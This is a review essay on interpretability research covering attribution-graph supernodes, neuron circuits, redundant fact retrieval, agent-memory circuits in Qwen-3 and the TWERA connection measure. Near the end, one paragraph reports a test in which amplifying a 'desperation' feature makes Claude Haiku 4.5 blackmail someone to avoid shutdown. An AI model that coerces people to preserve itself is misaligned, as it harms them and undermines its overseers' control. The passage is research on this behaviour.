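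They tested this on 100 two-step questions in Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the middle step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed suitable features that were in the graph, and in the third, the graph contained none.

However, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and Gemma's top three predictions, and it can surely name the state Dallas is in. The 97 successes are therefore good evidence that the graphs contain features for the middle step, but weaker evidence that the method could discover an unexpected step. On arithmetic, where the steps are less obvious, Patel and colleagues found the groups too coarse to capture the known structure.

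The method also does not use each feature's layer, token position or connections to other features. A group with a consistent meaning may therefore not be a single stage, because its features may act at different points in the computation.

Much of the evaluation tests only whether the features in a group have related meanings. Given a group's description, a language model picked out the group's member from ten feature descriptions 81% of the time when the method used the 50 most influential features, compared with 67% for human-made groups. This shows that the groups are coherent in meaning, but not that their members work together in Gemma. The middle-step groups were also tested causally. Switching them off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it, including on questions that Gemma originally got wrong.

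### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Probe prompting, introduced in November 2025, groups features by how they respond to variations on the original prompt. A language model writes four or five variations, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then sort the features by where they are active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes in the Texas group, while a feature in a later layer that peaks on small words just before "Austin" goes in the "say Austin" group. On the Dallas graph, the method put 458 features into eight groups, which carried 53% of the influence from prompt to output.

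Birardi and Paulo tested the groups with swaps like the one from Texas to California. They suppressed the features for one example, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the second example's answer. As a control, they repeated each swap with the same number of random features in each layer, drawn from outside the groups.

| What the prompt asks for | Pairs | Success with grouped features | Success with random features |
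|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Human-made groups exist only for the Dallas graph. Of 49 swaps from other states to Texas, 40 succeeded with the automatic groups and 38 with the human-made groups, so the two work about equally well.

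The success rates are best cases, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups and searched for a strength that worked. They did the same for the random features, so the comparison is fair. But a swap that amplifies the capital group can succeed by promoting the answer directly, without using the state, so the 72.8% doesn't measure how often the state features alone can redirect the answer.

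In three of the four tasks, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the grouped features did, although they rarely produced the new one. A fall in the probability of the right answer is therefore weak evidence that a group has a particular role. A swap that produces a predicted answer is stronger evidence than the drop to 52.7% in ADAG or the effect of switching off the groups of Patel and colleagues.

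### The same steps in neurons

The features used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku belong to a substitute network, so the steps could partly reflect how that network represents the model. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself. Researchers had mostly set them aside, partly because circuits built from them seemed too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which ADAG builds on, attributes this apparent size partly to how earlier work compared neurons with features.

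Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. On a test of subject-verb agreement, switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a more accurate gradient method, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour.

They then traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and found 257 important neurons. They chose 23 of these that had particularly meaningful descriptions, and the 23 neurons fell into six groups matching those of Lindsey and colleagues.

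| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | no |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | yes |

The match with the earlier diagram is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers knew that diagram when they chose the 23 neurons and left out more than 200 others. The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, and for five of the six groups this changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. The meaning of the sixth group, "state", fits the diagram, but this test gave no sign that the answer depends on it.

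Arora and colleagues scaled the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. On a majority of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron is a hub, meaning it recurs across prompts, and it acts like a gate that opens the last step when active.

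We would expect the switch to "Texas" if the model had already found the state and then failed to look up its capital. But "Texas" is also a natural second guess for any question about the state containing Dallas, so the model could switch to it even if it computed the two answers separately. The California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore stronger evidence that one step feeds the next.

### Are neurons and learned features different units?

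Neurons and transcoder features are related, so the two analyses confirm each other less strongly than independent analyses would. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely matched those of the same neuron in the layer.

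In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. They were much rarer in early layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested.

Agreement between features and neurons is therefore partly a result of their similarity in late steps such as "say Austin". It is more informative for early steps such as Dallas to Texas, where features and neurons differ more. This applies most directly to transcoders trained separately for each layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku spans layers, and in two small transcoders of that type, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less.

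Shabalin and Piotrowski also have evidence that the remaining features are less reliable. When they trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs, and nearly half of those were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small input changes. The similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for the remaining features.

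Transcoders still have advantages. They rebuild the MLP's output more accurately, and they often have a separate feature for a two-word phrase, whereas a neuron is almost never dedicated to one. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had cleaner features for the colour. Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are only weakly active.

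However, weak activity may have little effect on the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised MLPs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role in the model's circuits or one role that mattered far more than the others.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that neurons are the natural building blocks of a network.

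These results make neurons a serious alternative to transcoder features, especially in later layers. Neurons avoid the errors of a substitute network, but they still need to be grouped, because Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### One fact, several routes

A diagram with an arrow from Dallas to Texas suggests that the model retrieves the state in a single operation. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined how many layers such a retrieval needs. They studied single facts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They paired each prompt with another that has a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Their method has three steps:

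1. Take the activations at the tokens of Merkel's name after some layer, and copy them into all later layers at those tokens, so that no later layer can change them. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the necessary processing.
2. Send the initial vectors for the name directly to a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with activations from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.
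3. Repeat from the layer just reached, each time jumping as far ahead as possible without losing the answer.

In one illustration, jumping from the initial vectors to layer 5 changes the model's answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves the answer "German". The next jump can go from layer 4 to layer 8. Layers 4 and 8 are therefore needed to process the name, while layers 5 to 7 can be skipped.

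They applied this to 2,000 facts in each of two models. The necessary processing ended on average at layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. The paths averaged 5.9 and 8.0 steps respectively, including the initial vectors, so retrieving a fact usually takes more than one layer.

These layers are more scattered in Qwen than in Llama. About 79% of the main paths in Qwen were non-contiguous, meaning they skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama.

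Hochman and colleagues looked for backup paths by letting the search continue past the layer where processing normally ends. They found a different sufficient path for about 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended later, on average at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

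The backup routes reach as deep as they do partly because the search always jumps as far as it can, which favours late layers. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with earlier activations from the Merkel prompt instead of activations from the Gates prompt, the backup paths in Llama ended at about layer 18. Hochman and colleagues also leave open whether the model uses these routes in normal runs. The experiments show only that later layers can retrieve the fact when the earlier ones can't, not that the model retrieves every fact twice.

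On many facts, later tokens need information from the name at intermediate layers as well as its finished representation. Hochman and colleagues showed this by inserting the finished representation into all later layers while giving the earlier layers activations from the other prompt. The model should still have answered correctly if retrieval were a self-contained step that passed on only its final result, but it failed on 45% of the facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen.

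The link from Dallas to Texas is the same general kind of fact that Hochman and colleagues tested, although they didn't test chains of facts. Their results are compatible with the order Dallas, Texas, Austin, since a stage can spread over many layers. But the results make it risky to treat the Texas supernode as the place where the model stores or retrieves the fact. Other components may be able to supply "Texas" if the supernode's features fail, much as backup heads take over in the name circuit.

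Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view by studying individual neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and they found that models recall facts through several paths. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The steps can therefore remain readable even when no small set of components is essential to them.

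## Agent memory: a late hub shared by two operations

The circuit that links Dallas to Austin runs in one pass through the model. Many applications instead call a model several times and pass text from one call to the next. Agent memory does this to keep facts about a user between conversations. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuits behind such calls in four Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It reports that storing a fact and using it later share a hub in the last layers.

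### Three operations, each with its own stages

The main subject is mem0, an open-source memory system that calls the model for three operations. The write operation extracts facts from a conversation. The manage operation compares a new fact with a similar stored one and decides whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. The read operation answers a question from memories that a separate search has retrieved.

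Each call starts fresh with its own prompt, so the write operation can affect the read operation only through the text it stores. The three operations are steps of a program, whereas the stages of a circuit occur within a single call.

Errors in these calls are easy to miss because a wrong answer can still be a valid command. In one example, the 0.6B model received a fact unrelated to a stored memory and answered "UPDATE", which overwrote that memory. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the current version only adds facts, because updates and deletions sometimes destroyed useful information. The findings on the manage operation therefore concern the older design.

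Mao and colleagues used short prompts that break off partway through the model's structured answer:

| Operation | The prompt ends with | Example of the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Write | `{"facts":"User` | is |
| Manage | `{"event":"` | UPDATE |
| Read | `{"answer":"` | Summer |

They traced only this next word, which for the write operation is usually a verb. The circuit therefore covers how the stored sentence begins, but not later words such as "Hawaii" in "User is planning a trip to Hawaii".

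For each operation and model size, they built attribution graphs for 200 prompts that the model handled correctly. The features came from Hanna and colleagues' transcoders for Qwen-3, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to study whether these models plan words ahead.

### The write circuit

For the message "Im planning a trip to Hawaii", Mao and colleagues describe three stages in Qwen-3 8B, which has 36 layers:

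1. Features at layer 22 respond to the subject, "I".
2. Features at layer 28 respond to particular words, such as "planning".
3. About ten features around layer 34, the hub, act at the end of the prompt and combine input from many kinds of words. Mao and colleagues call this category aggregation.

They found this order by starting at the input and following the strongest edge at each step, which gave the path 22 → 28 → 34 → 35. Another of the five leading paths runs through layers 23, 25, 29, 30, 31 and 35, skipping layers 28 and 34.

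The labels fit new graphs fairly well. First-person subjects made up 33 of the 37 words linked to a layer-22 feature, and "plan" or "planning" made up 12 of the 15 linked to a layer-28 feature. The leading hub feature appeared in 45 of 60 graphs and was connected to 96 different words. That supports the idea that many inputs converge on the hub, but it doesn't show that the hub sorts them into categories.

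There is little causal evidence for the first two stages. The 30 features that recur most often in the write graphs all lie in layer 27 or later. The main ablation experiment removed only the top ten of these, so it didn't test the subject features at layer 22.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether features affect the output directly or through later features. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Strengthening the features for "accountant" made "an" more likely. When they froze all the other features, the same change lowered the probability of "an" as often as it raised it, so the "accountant" features must act largely through later ones. Mao and colleagues report no equivalent test between layers 22, 28 and 34, where it would help.

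### The manage circuit and the placing of boundaries

In the 8B model's manage circuit, features in layers 13 to 18 respond to the content of the two facts, regardless of the decision. Features that differ between decisions appear in layers 19 to 28. One feature at layer 28 was among the leading features in 92% of the graphs where the model chose "UPDATE", and 73% of the graphs that contained it were updates. The feature is therefore correlated with the update decision but may not cause it. The decisions also share many features. For updates and deletions, shared features outnumber decision-specific ones by about two to one.

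Mao and colleagues later use these circuits to diagnose failures, and there they group the features by bands of layers:

| Circuit | Main path in the circuit analysis | Groups in the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 22 → 28 → 34 → 35 | 20–24, 25–30, 31–35 |
| Manage | 14 → 18 → 35 | 13–18, 19–28 |

The difference matters most for the write hub. Of the 30 most recurrent write features, 13 lie in layers 34 and 35 and another 14 in layers 31 to 33. The wider band therefore expands the last group from 13 features to 27, and the added features lie outside the cluster that the circuit analysis calls the hub. For the manage circuit, the analysis and the diagnosis use the same two bands, but the circuit's main path goes from layer 18 straight to layer 35, skipping the layers where the decision is supposed to form.

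The layer ranges also differ between models. The 4B model also has 36 layers, but its features for the content of the facts are in layers 24 to 28, where the 8B model already has features for particular decisions. The ranges describe roughly where each role occurs in one model, and the evidence doesn't establish a sharp boundary between them.

### A hub defined by recurrence

To find the hub, Mao and colleagues took the 20 leading features from each graph and counted how many of the 200 graphs contained each feature. In the 8B model, the typical feature appeared in one graph, while the top ten for each circuit appeared in at least 76. They call these recurring features a hub if they also cluster in a few late layers. The term therefore refers to recurrence across prompts, so a feature could qualify even with few connections in any one graph.

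Recurrence can be misleading because all the prompts for one operation share a template. In the 0.6B model, some write features appeared in all 200 graphs, yet ablating the top ten changed the probability of the next word by less than one percentage point.

But the output format alone cannot explain the 8B hub. The manage prompt also ends inside a quoted field, yet the hub feature that recurs most often is not among the leading manage features.

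A second memory system, A-MEM, stores memories as linked notes, and its manage operation also rewrites the descriptions of older notes. The hub does appear in that operation, so it seems to be involved more when the model writes text based on its context than when it picks a command. The two systems share 13 of their 30 leading read features at 8B, five of their write features and three of their manage features.

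Mao and colleagues place writing and reading in one family of circuits and managing in another. At 8B the difference is small. Write and read share six of their 30 leading features, write and manage share three, and read and manage share five. The families separate more clearly at 14B, where write and read share five features and write and manage share none.

### Ablation across model sizes

Mao and colleagues tested the features' causal effect by setting the top ten to zero on 60 held-out prompts and measuring the change in the predicted word's probability. For comparison, they also zeroed random active features from the same layers and token position. In the 4B write circuit, for example, the probability fell by 0.695 when they zeroed the circuit's features and rose by 0.002 when they zeroed the random ones.

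| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

The two near-zero values at 0.6B are consistent with no effect, and all the others are clearly above zero. The hub first appears at 4B, in layers 32 to 35, and lies in layers 37 to 39 of the 40-layer 14B model. Mao and colleagues conclude that the write and read circuits are concentrated in a few features at 4B and spread over more features in larger models. The drop after 4B fits this, but the write effect rises again between 8B and 14B.

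Part of the pattern may come from the transcoders, since the 0.6B and 14B models had a sparser type than the other two. When Mao and colleagues switched between two transcoder types on Gemma 3 4B, the write effect fell from 0.29 to 0.20, but the hub stayed at layer 31. Effect sizes are therefore only roughly comparable across the table.

The order in which the circuits appear is more robust. In Gemma 3 1B, the manage effect was 0.27, while the write and read effects were only 0.06 and 0.05. At 4B, the write and read effects rose to 0.29 and 0.33, and a late hub appeared.

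Mao and colleagues summarise this as control before content, meaning that small models can make memory decisions before they can reliably extract or use the facts. But the 0.6B model has some way of extracting facts, despite the missing circuits. It responded correctly on all the prompts they traced, and in the full system it stored the right fact for 54% of the questions. It either uses more than ten features to do this or relies on parts of the model that the method doesn't trace.

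### Moving the hub's state between prompts

Ablation shows that the hub matters, but not what information it passes on. Mao and colleagues therefore copied the activations of ten hub features from one read prompt, the donor, into an unrelated one, the recipient. In the 8B model, this changed the top prediction on 110 of 200 prompts and lowered the probability of the original answer by 47 percentage points, but it never produced the donor's answer.

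By contrast, the features inserted in the California swap on the Dallas prompt led the model to a specific new answer, "Sacramento". The memory hub's ten features evidently don't carry enough information to determine the answer.

Mao and colleagues infer that the hub carries a "transferable state" that affects how the model uses its context. The result supports a weaker claim, that the hub's activity differs between prompts and that the wrong activity does damage. Showing a transfer would require some property of the donor to appear in the recipient's output.

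The control is also weak. It used other features from the same layers, chosen by shifting index numbers, and changed no predictions. Most transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt, so many of the control features may have been zero in both donor and recipient, in which case copying them would have changed nothing inside the model. A donor prompt with the same answer as the recipient would have been a stricter control.

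In the 4B model, the transplant changed none of the 200 predictions, although ablating its leading read features has a large effect. The 4B hub therefore seems to send nearly the same signal on every read prompt, perhaps one that the model needs for any answer. In the 14B model, the transplant changed ten predictions, and Mao and colleagues suggest that ten features are too few to capture a more distributed computation.

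Mao and colleagues also moved hub states between operations in the 8B model. Inserting a state from a write prompt into read prompts changed 20 of 200 predictions, while inserting read states into write prompts changed 185. The write states disturbed the read prompts less than states from other read prompts did. If the hub's state described how to read a memory, the write states should have disturbed them more. The strength of the inserted activations may matter more than their content, and they point to a larger range of activity in the read circuit.

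### Is there a direction specific to memory?

Mao and colleagues describe the hub as recruited rather than created. In one sense this must be true, because a prompt cannot add features to a model. Their finding that the same cluster is active when the facts appear as ordinary context, with no mention of memory, is more informative. It shows that the hub is part of the underlying model and not exclusive to memory prompts. But that model has already been instruction-trained, as Hanna and Ameisen note of the Qwen-3 family, so the experiments don't show whether pretraining alone produces the hub.

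The next question is whether memory prompts use the hub in a special way. Mao and colleagues averaged the hub's activity z over prompts whose memory held the right answer and prompts whose memory held a wrong one, and subtracted its activity without any memory:

d = ½(z_right + z_wrong) − z_none.

They then asked general questions, such as the capital of France, with a wrong answer in memory. They added β times d to the hub and measured

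M = log P(answer in memory) − log P(answer the model already knew).

If d makes the model rely on the memory, a positive β should raise M and a negative β should lower it. This happened in the 14B model, where M rose by 0.30 at β = 1 and fell by 0.43 at β = −1. In the 8B model, M rose by 0.10 and fell by 0.53. In the 4B model, both values of β lowered M by about 0.4, which looks like general damage.

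To test whether d is specific to memory, they computed a second direction from prompts that gave the same facts as plain context. The two directions are related but measurably different, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.94 for directions from two halves of the memory data.

The steering results are harder to accept. Both tests added a direction with β = 1, which by Mao and colleagues' definition should raise M. Adding the memory direction to memory prompts instead lowered M by 2.30, and adding the plain-context direction to plain-context prompts raised it by only 0.32. Mao and colleagues attribute the fall to dampening the direction, although they added it, and take the two results as evidence that only memory prompts use a working direction.

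On plain-context prompts, the memory direction raised M by 1.02. Mao and colleagues' definition predicts this increase for a direction that makes a model rely on its context, although they call it the wrong sign. The signs may contain a reporting error, but as reported they don't support a mechanism that works only for memory.

### Strengthening the circuits

If the write and read circuits limit how well the memory system works, amplifying them might help. Mao and colleagues multiplied the activity of a larger set of write and read features and measured how often the right fact entered the store:

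| Model | Unchanged | 2× | 3× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 54.0% | 53.2% | 51.8% | 21.8% | 54.6% |
| 4B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 74.4% | 21.8% | 86.6% |
| 8B | 90.0% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| 14B | 92.2% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 79.4% | 96.4% |

Only the 8B model improved at every strength, and only by two to three percentage points. Its accuracy on the final questions rose from 57.4% to at most 59.8%, and at tenfold strength it fell slightly. The 14B model had the largest gain in the table at tenfold strength, but it became much worse at fivefold strength.

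The circuit failed at five times its normal activity and recovered at ten, so it didn't merely need a stronger signal. Amplifying random features fivefold changed the results by less than one point, so the collapse isn't a general effect of larger activations. The collapse also occurred in the 0.6B model, where ablation had found no write or read circuit. Hanna and Ameisen had more success amplifying the features for a planned word fivefold, which made the models much better at choosing "an" in cases where the models had failed. Those features stood for one specific word, whereas Mao and colleagues amplified many features with different roles at once.

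### Finding the operation that failed

Mao and colleagues also used the circuits to work out which operation had caused a wrong final answer. They chose 30 characteristic features for each operation and ablated each set in turn. They attributed the error to the operation whose features, when ablated, most reduced the probability of the model's top prediction.

On 193 failures of the 8B system, this identified the right operation in 147 cases (76.2%), with about the same accuracy for all three operations. The most common mistake, in 21 cases, was confusing manage failures with read failures.

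| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules based on the text of the answer | 45.4% |
| Always choosing the most common failure | 51.0% |
| Choosing the operation with the most uncertain output | 51.5% |
| Trained classifier (logistic regression) | 63.4% |
| Circuit features | 76.2% |

The 51% baseline for always choosing "read" doesn't match the failure counts. There were 76 write, 38 manage and 79 read errors, so always choosing "read" would be right in 79 of 193 cases, or 41%. The baselines may have come from a different set of failures, which makes the 13-point lead over the classifier uncertain.

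The procedure also runs the model "on the failure instance" without specifying which of the three prompts that means. If it is the failed operation's prompt, the method could score well by recognising the type of prompt, without detecting anything about the failure.

Accuracy was lower in the other models, at 57.1% for 4B and 70.4% for 14B. With the 8B model, accuracy was 68.3% and 72.5% on two other memory benchmarks. Accuracy also fell to 66.2% when the manage operation compared each new fact with ten stored memories instead of five. These figures suggest that the feature sets differ usefully between operations. They don't confirm the stages within each operation, because the method removes all of an operation's features together.

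### What frozen attention leaves out

The most important limitation, which applies to every circuit in this study, is that Mao and colleagues held attention fixed in both the attribution graphs and the ablation experiments. The results therefore omit any effect a feature has by changing where later heads attend.

Memory tasks depend heavily on attention. In the write example, the subject feature acts at "I" and the hub acts at the end of the prompt, so attention heads must carry the information between them. In the 8B model's read graphs, features at the tokens of the retrieved memories account for 62% of the attribution. The graphs can show the result of moving that information, but not how the model selected the relevant memory. This limit may also explain the small write and read effects in the 0.6B model, if it copies facts mainly through attention.

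*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It calculates how much each attention head contributes to an edge between two features, and further trains a model to make its attention sparser. In ten graphs from GPT-2, the sparser model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. The same calculation on the memory prompts could identify the heads that bring a retrieved fact to the hub. Explaining why those heads attend to one memory and not another would still require experiments that let attention change.

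## Telling similar features apart by the features they feed

Mao and colleagues identified the memory hub by how often its features recur, which does not show what those features do. The usual labels, based on the texts that activate a feature and the output tokens it promotes, can also leave this unclear, because two features with similar labels may affect the output through different later features.

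### Two features for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, gives the example of a model that answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active cross-layer transcoder features, A and B, look almost the same. Both respond to green in code, promote green-related tokens, and are active on the same token in similar middle layers.

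Inhibiting B changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting A leaves it as "Green". A feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes (such as #6dbe5b), including one that predicts the next digits of a code. B feeds features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

If A is about colour codes, it should matter when the answer is a code. The researchers asked for the hex value of green, and inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The list of downstream features therefore led to a correct prediction about a new prompt. The researchers don't report what inhibiting B does on that prompt, so the code may depend on both features.

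### Virtual weights and TWERA

Listing what a feature feeds requires a measure of connection that doesn't depend on a single prompt. For two features at the same token, the main part of an attribution-graph edge is the source's activation times its match with the target. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that only the activation depends on the input. The match is fixed, and researchers call it a virtual weight. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write at several layers before the target reads, so Ameisen and colleagues add these writes together:

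V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t.

Here d_s,ℓ is the direction that source s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that target t reads. The sum runs from the source's layer through the layer before the target's.

Raw virtual weights can be hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many connected it to features with no clear link to games. Because all features share the residual stream, almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a substantial share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active on the same token.

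To correct for this, Ameisen and colleagues devised target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA_st = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where a_s and a_t are the two activations and E is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. If the two are never active together, TWERA is zero. Unlike ADAG's similarity scores, TWERA describes connections over a whole body of text.

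Take an invented source feature whose activation is 2 whenever it is active, and three targets whose activation is 1 whenever they are active:

| Target | Raw weight | Tokens with target active | Tokens with both active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 100 | 1 | 5 × 2/100 = 0.1 |
| Q | 1 | 50 | 40 | 1 × 80/50 = 1.6 |
| R | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 0.1 × 40/20 = 0.2 |

P has by far the largest raw weight but falls to last place because it is almost never active together with the source.

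R shows a weakness of the method. R's raw weight is a fiftieth of P's, but R ranks higher because it is active only when the source is. Ameisen and colleagues found many real pairs with a tiny virtual weight and a high TWERA, so the correction raises weak connections as well as removing misleading ones. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, also object that the ranking depends on which texts the researcher averages over. They instead keep only unusually large virtual weights, use them to predict which tokens should activate a feature, and run the model to check. This avoids coactivation statistics but works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context.

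TWERA also underestimates inhibition. If a source reliably suppresses a target, the two are rarely active together, so the score is close to zero. A list of the features a gate affects most could therefore omit the later-stage features it blocks.

### Predicting which feature will change the answer

To test whether downstream features help in general, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, using different information each time. The researchers varied the order in which they listed the features and averaged the results.

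The score is the normalised rank of the right feature:

(predicted rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1).

The score is 0 if the right feature ranks first and 1 if it ranks last. If it ranks second, the score is 0.25 in a group of five and 0.5 in a group of three. Random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
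| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, Opus did little better than chance, partly because the researchers chose features that this information could not easily separate. Adding downstream features helped more than adding output tokens, but the gain was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means an average rank of 2.4, compared with 3 for random ordering.

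The test was also small. If the groups count equally, moving the right feature from last to first in just one group would improve the average by 0.1, more than the 0.076 gained by adding downstream features to the examples. Anthropic reports no margin of error.

One prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire, and three candidate features promoted tokens related to blue. Their downstream features suggested that one was about colours in general, one about the red-green-blue system for encoding colours, and one about naming the colour blue. Inhibiting only the last one changed the answer from "blue" to "red".

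The gain is probably modest because TWERA describes a feature's typical connections, while the test measures its effect on one prompt. Feature A, for example, was irrelevant to one question about green but decisive for another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. Few features had a consistent effect that one direction could describe.

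Features that help recall facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied along a few directions. Features involved in copying or following a rule in the prompt mostly had scattered effects. The task partly explains this scatter, since a feature that helps copy random words cannot always promote the same word. Because the effects are scattered, a list of output tokens describes such a feature poorly.

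*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features steered the model much better when their top output tokens matched their effect on the generated text. Checking for this match requires an intervention, so it doesn't replace a prediction made in advance.

Anthropic also applied the method to features related to desperation. The test scenario gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which the model normally refuses to do. Only one candidate feature fed features about acting on desperation, while the others fed features about discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. Checking the downstream features therefore picked out the right candidate, but the experiment doesn't show that this feature normally drives such behaviour. Showing that would require inhibiting it in a case where the model resorts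 to blackmail without amplification.

### Connections that do nothing or do harm

A large virtual weight between unrelated features may be an interference weight, a connection that is useless or harmful to the model's predictions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that these arise because a model with more features than dimensions cannot keep all their directions perpendicular, so what one feature writes partly matches what unrelated features read. When they trained a small artificial network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were similar both times, but the interference weights were not. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size threshold could not separate them.

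Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

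When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight has makes the predictions worse. The effect is small because other paths outweigh it, and the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

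Some large weights are useful. For example, the largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text promote a Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters. But useful and harmful weights occur at every size, so size alone doesn't separate them.

Another feature is active mainly on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, but a second route through attention almost exactly cancels them. The most important inputs are negative weights from spaces and similar tokens, which keep the feature from responding to those tokens as it does to line breaks. TWERA tends to give such inhibitory connections low scores.

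Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness was similar to a modified version of expected attribution, the measure from which TWERA derives. This suggests that the top of a TWERA list is more reliable than the rest, although they tested only this one-layer model.

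Interference also makes it hard to define a hub by its outgoing connections. In this model, every transcoder feature has a virtual weight to each of the 4,096 output tokens, so all features have the same number of output connections until the researcher chooses a threshold. A threshold on raw size would count interference weights like the one to "utions".

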